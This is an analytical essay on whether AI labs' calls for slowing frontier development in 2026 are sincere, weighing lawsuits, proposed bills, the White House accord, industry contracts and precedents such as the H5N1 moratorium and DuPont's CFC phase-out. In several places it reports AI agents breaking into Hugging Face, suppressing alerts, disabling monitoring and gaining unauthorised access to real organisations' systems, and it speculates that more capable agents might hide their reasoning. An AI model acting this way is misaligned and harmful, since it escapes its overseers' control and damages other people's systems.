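The accident may reflect both OpenAI's own failings and a wider problem, since OpenAI missed warnings for weeks and other labs have had similar incidents. But a company facing a lawsuit has an interest in presenting its accident as a question about the future of humanity, which is a reason to be a little wary of that explanation.

The two sides also disagree about who noticed first. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. According to California's complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack.

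Much of Bonta's case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also said that OpenAI had told his investigators of 80 incidents involving loss of control and access to outside networks or websites, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). If disclosure mainly helps the people suing, labs will have a reason to disclose less, and incidents can't change the minds of rival labs that never read about them. METR's investigators recognised a similar problem, and admitted that not wanting to discourage labs from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their decisions about wording.

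### Incidents that led to no call for a pause

On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. Anthropic restricted access to the model but did not call for a pause mechanism until June, when it gave recursive self-improvement as the reason.

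Suppose security researchers use an AI model to find a critical flaw in software that much of the web depends on, and word leaks before everyone has installed the fix. This could harm far more people than the attack on Hugging Face, but it would be a weak argument for a pause.

The model would have done what people asked of it, so nobody would have learned anything new about whether labs can control their models. The flaw would already have been in the software, so the obvious remedy would be to fix software faster. Slower AI progress might even leave the flaw for criminals to find.

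Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, but allegations of harm to people, including deaths, have not produced calls for a pause either. According to Boone, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI pointed to its protections for children in response and promised to improve the model.

So the size of the harm doesn't predict how the labs respond. The Hugging Face incident was unusual because no person had directed the attack, it involved the kind of model that every frontier lab is building, and the agents had written down what they were thinking. The labs could read how hundreds of agents had talked one another into the attack. Labs can repair a product fault like bad medical advice, but this incident gave them reason to doubt whether they could rely on repairs with the next generation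 of models.

An existing proposal also helped. Anthropic had spent June explaining what a coordinated slowdown would need, and the letter came out while people were still arguing about the break-in. If the same incident had happened in 2024, OpenAI might have only fixed its test environment.

### The influenza moratorium of 2012

Scientists have stopped their own research under public pressure before. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In December 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that journals leave out details that might help someone copy the work, and a loud public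 argument followed.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in a letter to *Nature* and *Science* that they would stop experiments of this kind for 60 days. They defended the research as important for public health, and wanted time to explain its benefits and to let governments and institutions discuss how to handle it. Nobody had fallen ill, and the researchers had not changed their minds about the danger, so this is about as clear a case as one could find of researchers stopping because of what the public would tolerate.

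The 60-day moratorium lasted just over a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February advised the researchers to extend it, and they did. Meanwhile the advisory board reversed its position, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June. On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared the moratorium over. They argued that it had served its purpose in countries that had settled the conditions for doing the work safely. Laboratories in the United States or with American funding had to wait a little longer for the US government to finish its rules.

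The moratorium held because it covered only one kind of experiment, a few dozen people could speak for almost everyone who did it, and most of those researchers depended on public money. They also had no customers to lose. A researcher who broke the moratorium would have risked a grant, whereas a lab that breaks an AI pause might win the market. The moratorium is therefore a better precedent for a narrow limit, such as Amodei's wait before a new model works on its successor, than for a halt to all training.

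The researchers themselves also decided when to stop and when to restart, and they restarted once officials had written rules, even though the virus was as dangerous as before. A voluntary AI pause that began because of public anger could end the same way, with agreed procedures but no better understanding of alignment.

Actual accidents led to a pause about three times as long as the voluntary one. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the US government suspended funding for research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The researchers affected could not decide when the suspension ended, and the government did not lift it until December 2017.

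### Does the effect fade?

Amodei outlined a law in November, four months after the disclosure, and OpenAI proposed its capability limits at the end of that month. If the labs had only been managing bad publicity, they should have lost interest in slowing down by then. The lawsuit had put the incident back in the news two weeks before OpenAI's proposal, so some of this may still have been publicity management, but limits on perplexity would be an odd response to a complaint about an unsafe test environment.

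By December, however, the labs were arguing about how to measure intelligence and hardly discussing how to keep agents inside a test. OpenAI's most expensive measure, halting work, was also its most temporary. Some of that work was already restarting in August, while the monitoring requirements had no end date. One would expect this from any company after an accident, since procedures cost little once they exist and a stopped training run costs more every week.

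Outside investigators may find the next incident harder to learn from. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the people who examined the attack, calls it a major warning shot and says it might be the last. These agents left more than 70,000 messages and files and did not try to hide their reasoning. A more capable group might leave much less behind, and the labs would then have no transcript to persuade them when they decide whether to slow down.

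## Does pressure from lawmakers move the labs?

Berkowitz reported that around the time of Amodei's September essay, legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI. An executive who expects a law may ask for one he can accept, whether or not he believes his own warnings. But heading off a harsher law is only one political reason a lab might want regulation.

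### Three reasons to ask for a law

A lab that only wanted to prevent a harsher law would lose interest in its own milder proposal once the harsher bill failed.

A lab might instead want *preemption*, a federal law that overrides state laws, because a company that sells the same model in every state would rather satisfy one regulator than fifty. The lab might accept quite strict federal rules in exchange.

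A lab might also want rules that burden its rivals more than itself, a strategy economists call *raising rivals' costs*. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $100 million a year on audits and paperwork. That is about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, at its October run rate of $81 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $200 million. If the start-up gives up, some of its customers may switch to Anthropic, which could gain more from them than it spent on the audits.

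All three motives can lead to regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation in 1971. A few firms each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while the cost to the public is spread over millions of people who hardly notice it, so the firms lobby harder. Regulators may also depend on the industry for expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed.

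This matters because the labs modeled their proposals on such regulators. Axios reported that by mid-July, Amodei wanted an agency like the FAA with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the body that American brokers fund to police themselves under federal oversight. Altman wanted a US-led forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Hassabis's version is the most vulnerable to capture, since the labs would fund it and it would begin with voluntary reviews.

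### What the states had done

By September 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI safety. California's, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than Anthropic earns in seven minutes. New York's law has similar requirements. Neither law limits how fast a lab may improve its models.

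These laws posed little threat to the labs, but their sponsors wanted more. On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The labs would negotiate it among themselves, and third parties would verify compliance. The five legislators thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not offer the framework as a replacement for laws.

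Amodei published his essay nine days after the legislators made their request. He may have been responding to them in part, but the phrase "pace the frontier" was already in the employees' July letter, so the legislators seem to have borrowed the labs' vocabulary. They also asked for voluntary action, which a lab could have taken by opening talks with its rivals, without asking Washington for binding rules.

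In July there was some evidence that the labs wanted to escape state laws. Axios found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted the United States to set the terms, rather than a patchwork of states. The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), already before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a national framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. A lab that cared only about the patchwork could have campaigned for that bill without mentioning the speed of AI development.

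The labs have since moved away from preemption. Days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements but promised to keep supporting state legislation that strengthened AI safety, according to ABC News. In November Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic would then face a federal regulator as well as state rules, which would do little to simplify its compliance.

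### The bill to ban superintelligence

Also on 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much harsher proposal to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In March he had tried to slow the industry by introducing the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). The moratorium would have lasted until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI.

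*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The act would stop work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would also supervise removing dangerous capabilities and destroying any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

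The bill's full text, which the sponsors unveiled on 23 September, may reach further than its title suggests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical analysis in a libertarian magazine, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors believe that current models can automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models already in use. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

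So a lab had strong reasons to dislike this bill, and proposing a waiting period of 60 to 90 days might look mild by comparison. But the labs had helped create demand for the bill. In its press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to halt or pause if their models became too dangerous, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Sanders's case for the ban also relied on AI leaders' public admissions that they did not fully understand the technology.

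Some of the labs' employees went further and endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, expected the current path to end in existential catastrophe.

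If the labs' main aim had been to avoid a harsh law, their warnings in June and July were a strange way to go about it. A company that fears prohibition doesn't usually tell legislators that its product may slip out of control. (It might do so if it thought prohibition was coming anyway, but Sanders had not yet proposed his ban when Anthropic asked for the option to pause.)

### The midterm elections

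Sanders wanted the ban to become a campaign issue. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Ambitious governors were already doing so. Within two weeks of Amodei's essay, Newsom ordered his administration to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's Wes Moore released a plan to regulate AI.

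Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) is sceptical that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

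On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He later proposed a "skinny bill" to prevent unchecked self-improvement until people had better control of the situation. According to Reason, he thought some Republicans might support it.

Casar's narrower ban is a more realistic threat to the labs than the original bill, because it is easier to pass than a new cabinet department. It also came closer to what the labs had been warning about. Within four weeks, Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which is what a lab would offer if it wanted to head off a ban. The defensive explanation therefore fits his November essay better than his September one. But he had already asked for government support for speed limits in September, when Republicans controlled Congress and Casar had not yet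 proposed the narrower ban.

### Trump, Johnson and Sacks

While Sanders was pushing the labs to stop, the people who controlled the federal government were pushing them to keep going. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, President Donald Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. He wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics.

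Legislators had been begging Johnson to act, but he also opposed a moratorium. He thought emergency legislation would mean losing the race to China, and he wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

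According to Axios, however, cyber fears had twice led administration officials to improvise restrictions on frontier models that summer, first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A lab whose release had just been delayed this way might well prefer a law, even a fairly strict one, because it could plan around it. That would give the lab a self-interested reason to support predictable reviews of new models, but not a slower pace of research.

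David Sacks made the most detailed case against the labs. He was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. He dared Altman and Amodei to slow down on their own and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

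Sacks also suspected the labs of wanting protection from lawsuits. If an AI model enabled a damaging cyberattack, its maker could face enormous claims under product-liability law, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks objected to any approval process that would override that liability, and to an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel".

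Sacks's worry about liability is reasonable, since a company with a government certificate could tell a jury that officials had approved its model. But under Amodei's November outline, compliance would not protect a company from liability. Either Amodei never wanted that protection, or he gave it up after Sacks complained. In both cases, Anthropic would gain less from the law than Sacks predicted.

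Liability is also a weak restraint on the largest risks. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion a year. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion a year. This gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster, and nobody could sue it after a disaster that killed everyone.

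Sacks's position on coordination is harder to defend. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but he opposed the antitrust waiver that would make such an agreement legally safe.

After the labs repeated their requests on 30 November, Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture because its costs were fixed. He wrote that big labs with a single model family could absorb them, but that the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses were building. In reply, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

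Sacks's argument applies fairly well to risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which cost roughly the same however much a company earns. It applies poorly to a speed limit, because a waiting period most slows the lab making the fastest progress. According to Axios, all three lab leaders wanted to regulate only frontier models, and under such a rule a start-up adapting a small model for a hospital wouldn't have to wait. If Amodei had wanted to raise his rivals' costs, he could have asked for the audits without the speed limit.

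Some critics on the left share the fear of capture but draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and thought rules were needed because commercial incentives would otherwise produce the worst outcomes. They object to who writes the rules, and Congress could meet that objection by passing a stricter law than Amodei's.

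### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump got the labs to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The accord takes its name from the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use that day in place of "artificial intelligence".

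Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that the companies agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor each frontier model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
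3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of these commitments limits how fast they may train more capable models, requires them to wait between generations, or requires them to do more than fix the problem if the auditors find that a model is unsafe. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

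The four layers resemble how banks manage risk, and they might have helped at OpenAI that summer, when staff saw an alert and let the evaluation continue. But Zuckerberg and Huang, who opposed a coordinated slowdown, could sign the accord without changing their minds. Amodei could sign it too, and he told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated the matter as settled and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

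The accord is a useful test of the defensive explanation. By October the labs had a friendly president, a voluntary code that let them train as fast as they liked, and a Congress that wasn't going to pass the Sanders–Casar bill. A lab that had talked about pacing only to avoid a crackdown could have stopped, and many people in Washington would have welcomed that. In late October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability.

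Amodei wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on capability the same day, and Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. The labs had seen the election results by then, so their continued support for limits is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would have been if Republicans had kept Congress.

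### Did the labs ask for more than they faced?

The table compares the main proposals with the rules that lawmakers had passed or threatened.

| Proposal | Legally binding? | Effect on the speed of development | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's laws | Yes | None | Fines |
| Sanders–Casar bill | If Congress passes it | Halts advanced AI, bans superintelligence permanently | Corporate death penalty, up to 20 years in prison |
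| Casar's "skinny bill" | If Congress passes it | Restricts recursive self-improvement | Not yet specified |
| White House accord | No | None | None |
| Hassabis, July | Voluntary at first | None directly, though reviews could delay releases | Possible loss of market access later |
| Amodei, November | Yes, he wants a law | Wait of 60 to 90 days, and pacing of the frontier | Government could block training or release |
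| OpenAI, November | Wants every lab to commit | Limits on capability until safeguards are adequate | Not specified |

Amodei asked for far more than any existing American law required but far less than Sanders wanted. Whether this looks defensive depends on how likely the Sanders–Casar bill was to pass.

Suppose the bill would destroy a lab's entire value, while a law like Amodei's would cost it 5%. Suppose also that asking for the milder law raises that law's chance of passing from 10% to 40% and halves the harsher bill's chance. The request then has an expected cost of 1.5% of the lab's value (30% of 5%), so it is worthwhile only if the harsher bill originally had more than a 3% chance of becoming law. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a lab could rationally worry about an unlikely bill that would put it out of business.

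In September the chance of the bill becoming law soon was probably well below 3%. Fortune reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and it would also have needed either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The chance is higher now, although Trump can still veto bills until January 2029. Even an executive who was looking ahead to the 2028 presidential election would have had time to see the next Congress before volunteering for a law.

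Asking early also had political downsides. Basu called Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and Anthropic faced an administration that had already shown it was willing to restrict access to the company's models. A purely defensive lab would have worried more about officials in power than about a bill with almost no chance of passing.

The labs could have asked for less and still looked responsible. Republican Senator Josh Hawley had sponsored the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. Supporting federal evaluation would have answered the charge that labs opposed all oversight, and they would not have had to mention limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei went further than he had to. It is much less clear that Altman and Hassabis did, since Altman's September commitment was to admit evaluators and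 Hassabis's July proposal started with voluntary tests.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont also went from fighting regulation to supporting it. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence but promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable research showed a danger to health. For the next decade it opposed most limits.

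In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by the end of the century. In early 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its old promise and asked it to stop making CFCs. Its chairman refused, writing on 4 March that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists convened by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over much of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

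DuPont faced more credible pressure than the AI labs did in September. Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency the power to regulate CFCs, the agency had banned most aerosol uses in 1978, and a lawsuit had forced it to set a timetable for deciding on further rules. An American law that didn't cover European producers would have hurt DuPont most, so it had good reason to prefer an international limit. The labs similarly want to bind their rivals, which would make sense whether or not they were sincere.

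DuPont was also developing substitutes for CFCs. It had cut back this research around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, and told the public in 1986 that the substitutes could be ready in about five years if customers would pay for them. They cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were still legal. A law restricting CFCs would therefore create a market for DuPont's new products.

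DuPont's competitive position made this attractive. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and a company with large laboratories could hope to earn more from patented replacements. Some historians think this explains why DuPont changed its position. Others doubt that DuPont had much of a lead, since its British rival ICI was developing the same main substitute and began selling it at about the same time.

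The timing suggests that lawmakers and scientists influenced DuPont in different ways. Political pressure and the prospect of new products help to explain why the company accepted limits in 1986. They don't explain its reversal in March 1988, because the Montreal Protocol was already in place and the senators had just failed to persuade the company. The evidence had changed, and the protocol had made it much cheaper for DuPont to act on that evidence, since its competitors had to cut back as well.

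If AI labs behave like DuPont, a law that moderately slowed all of them might make them more willing to stop when they saw clear signs of danger. It also matters whether they have a product that regulation would make valuable. Anthropic might profit from a law that rewarded the safest models, but it has no replacement for frontier AI to sell during a pause. Frontier models are nearly all of its business, while CFCs were 2% of DuPont's.

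DuPont also did not control the evidence about its product. Independent scientists could measure ozone from the ground, aircraft and satellites, and the company could not redact their findings. By contrast, the labs hold much of the evidence about recursive self-improvement. A panel like the one that led DuPont to change its position would need the labs' permission to see that evidence, unless Congress gave the panel a right of access.

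## Do the labs act as they speak?

When DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, anyone could check over the next few years whether it had. Most of the AI labs' promises would be harder to check because they concern work inside the labs, where outsiders see little. But labs also sign contracts, sell shares, release models and pay lobbyists, and much of that is public.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

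Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can help people who already want the same outcome, such as two firms that would each pause if the other did. It does little to reassure anyone who suspects the speaker of wanting something else, because a liar could say the same words just as easily.

A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere party would find too expensive to imitate. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard example in 1973. Employers can learn something from a degree even if the course was useless, as long as able students find it easier to finish than other students do. Suppose being believed is worth B to a lab, and an act would cost it c if it is sincere and k if it is not. Outsiders can tell the two kinds of lab apart by the act only if

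c < B < k

For example, suppose being trusted is worth $1 billion, and admitting outside evaluators costs any lab $200 million in staff time and leaked secrets. A lab with something to hide also runs a 50% risk of exposure, which would cost it another $3 billion. Its expected cost is $1.7 billion, more than being trusted is worth, so only an honest lab would let the evaluators in. But if the lab can redact the evaluators' report, the risk of exposure might fall to 20%. The dishonest lab's expected cost would then be $800 million, so it would let them in too, and outsiders would learn nothing from the invitation.

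Even when a lab gives up a lot by acting, it still matters whether the lab can reverse the act and whether outsiders can check it.

### OpenAI's postponed share offering

On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He thought it would be "an ill-advised moment" to do so because of "everything happening with safety", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026).

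Outsiders can easily check that OpenAI hasn't listed, but it is harder to tell what it gave up by waiting. In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after its offering. A company that was going to wait for a better market anyway loses nothing by giving safety as its reason, and it can still list next year.

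Postponing a share sale also doesn't slow any training. The strongest reason to treat it as restraint is Altman's remark that OpenAI has to be free to put its mission ahead of profit and investors. A lab that expected to pause soon would be wise not to sell shares to the public first. Altman added that the company had discussed pausing as it reached new levels of capability, but he didn't commit to it.

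### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was skilled at hacking. According to Fudan University, about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Apple, received access, and Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 on 2 June. A week later it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

For nine weeks, Anthropic visibly gave up revenue by turning away customers who would have paid for its best model. But the restriction was also good publicity, and it gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to the model. Anthropic's own researchers could still use it. The restriction is good evidence that Anthropic will delay sales when it sees a specific danger, but almost no evidence about whether it will delay research.

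Anthropic made a more expensive choice, unrelated to the speed of AI development, when it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said this could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

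An insincere company would probably have given in, since few customers would have noticed a clause in a military contract. Still, the dispute shows how little one firm's refusal can achieve. Anthropic lost the business, and on 1 May, nine weeks after Trump's order, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks.

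Amodei wrote in November that at many points Anthropic had given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The Pentagon dispute supports the claim about revenue. The best evidence for the claim about its lead is the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. Six weeks is more than a token delay, but training runs are also delayed for ordinary reasons, and only someone inside Anthropic could tell whether this one would have been delayed anyway.

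### The access that evaluators received

In September, Anthropic promised evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and in November Amodei wrote that it had since begun working with them. METR has published findings that Anthropic may not have welcomed, including that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

But Anthropic redacted most of METR's strongest evidence and cut short METR's check on how the company divides its computing power. Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent, because they would work beside people earning several times their salary and might eventually apply for the same jobs. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

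METR took no payment, which answers part of this criticism but not the part about revocable access. A lab that can revoke access can stop a check that would have embarrassed it. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here, because METR had not reached a conclusion.

Anthropic has also published damaging information about itself without an evaluator making it do so, and outsiders might never have learned of it otherwise. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

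Altman promised in September to give evaluators the same kind of access. METR's six-day visit after the break-in is still the fullest outside look at OpenAI, but it came before that promise and covered a single incident.

### Computing contracts

While Anthropic was asking for a slowdown, it was signing some of the largest purchase agreements in business history. The Information, a technology news site, estimated its computing deals over the eleven months to August 2026 at up to $517 billion. In late October Anthropic filed a *prospectus*, the document a company must publish before it sells shares, which gave investors official figures. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the total at $475 billion or more for cloud computing and up to $750 billion including chip leases. By November Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments had reached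 $900.9 billion. These figures don't all cover the same things, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of growth.

Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how little its customers use Claude, and those customers can often leave with little or no notice. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. So about 80% of that spending went towards future models.

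These contracts make it more expensive for Anthropic to slow down alone, because customers could switch to a better model while Anthropic still had to pay its bills. They would hurt Anthropic less if a rule slowed every lab, because customers would have no better model to switch to. A lab that sincerely wanted such a rule could therefore sign them. But each new contract weakens Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely, because it makes stopping more expensive.

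A lab could limit this problem by negotiating the right to end contracts early. According to inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, either side can end Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, so leaving would cost about $3.75 billion. If the labs expect a slowdown, their next contracts should contain more such clauses.

OpenAI is in a similar position. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Ten months later, he agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development.

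### Have releases slowed?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after calling for a pause mechanism. Fudan University sees this as a mismatch between words and conduct. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic had asked for the means to pause and said it would not pause alone. But its release schedule showed no sign of caution.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun releasing models more often. In the year before the calls for a slowdown, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, an average of one every 86 days. By 28 October 2026 it had released at least four more large models (Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and Fable 5), an average of one every 66 days or less. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 in four months of 2025, then to GPT-5.6 in the next seven. Version numbers are arbitrary, so this doesn't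 show how fast the models improved.

Most of those releases came before 12 September. Since then, the clearest case of restraint has been OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra while it strengthened its safeguards. The delay can't have been very long, because in late October *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) already listed Astra as one reason for Anthropic's weak third quarter.

Release dates are a poor test of what the labs decided in September, though. A lab spends months training and testing a model, so the models that came out that autumn mostly resulted from earlier decisions. If Anthropic did move its next pretraining run from November to January, customers won't notice until 2027.

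### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, three days before it called for a pause mechanism, and published the full version on 26 October. In November Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About 2% of the shares sold came from existing shareholders, so nearly all the money went to the company.

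Karpf concludes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." The objection has some force, because going public gave Anthropic many new owners who want it to grow, just as its chief executive was asking to grow more slowly.

But those owners have little control over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Shareholders can sell, which would hurt employees who own shares, but they can't vote for a faster pace, so pressure from them wouldn't excuse Anthropic for racing.

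Anthropic's statements to those investors are harder to reconcile with Amodei's essays. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would not otherwise pace its development on its own. Five weeks later, and ten days after the offering was due to close, Amodei announced voluntary steps that included the 14-day wait.

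A cynic would say that Anthropic waited until it had the money. But it may still have been deciding in October, and the steps were small enough that few investors would have cared. Amodei's proposed law would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement without banning it, so it is compatible with the plan. But the plan makes sense only if Anthropic expects the limit to be loose or far off.

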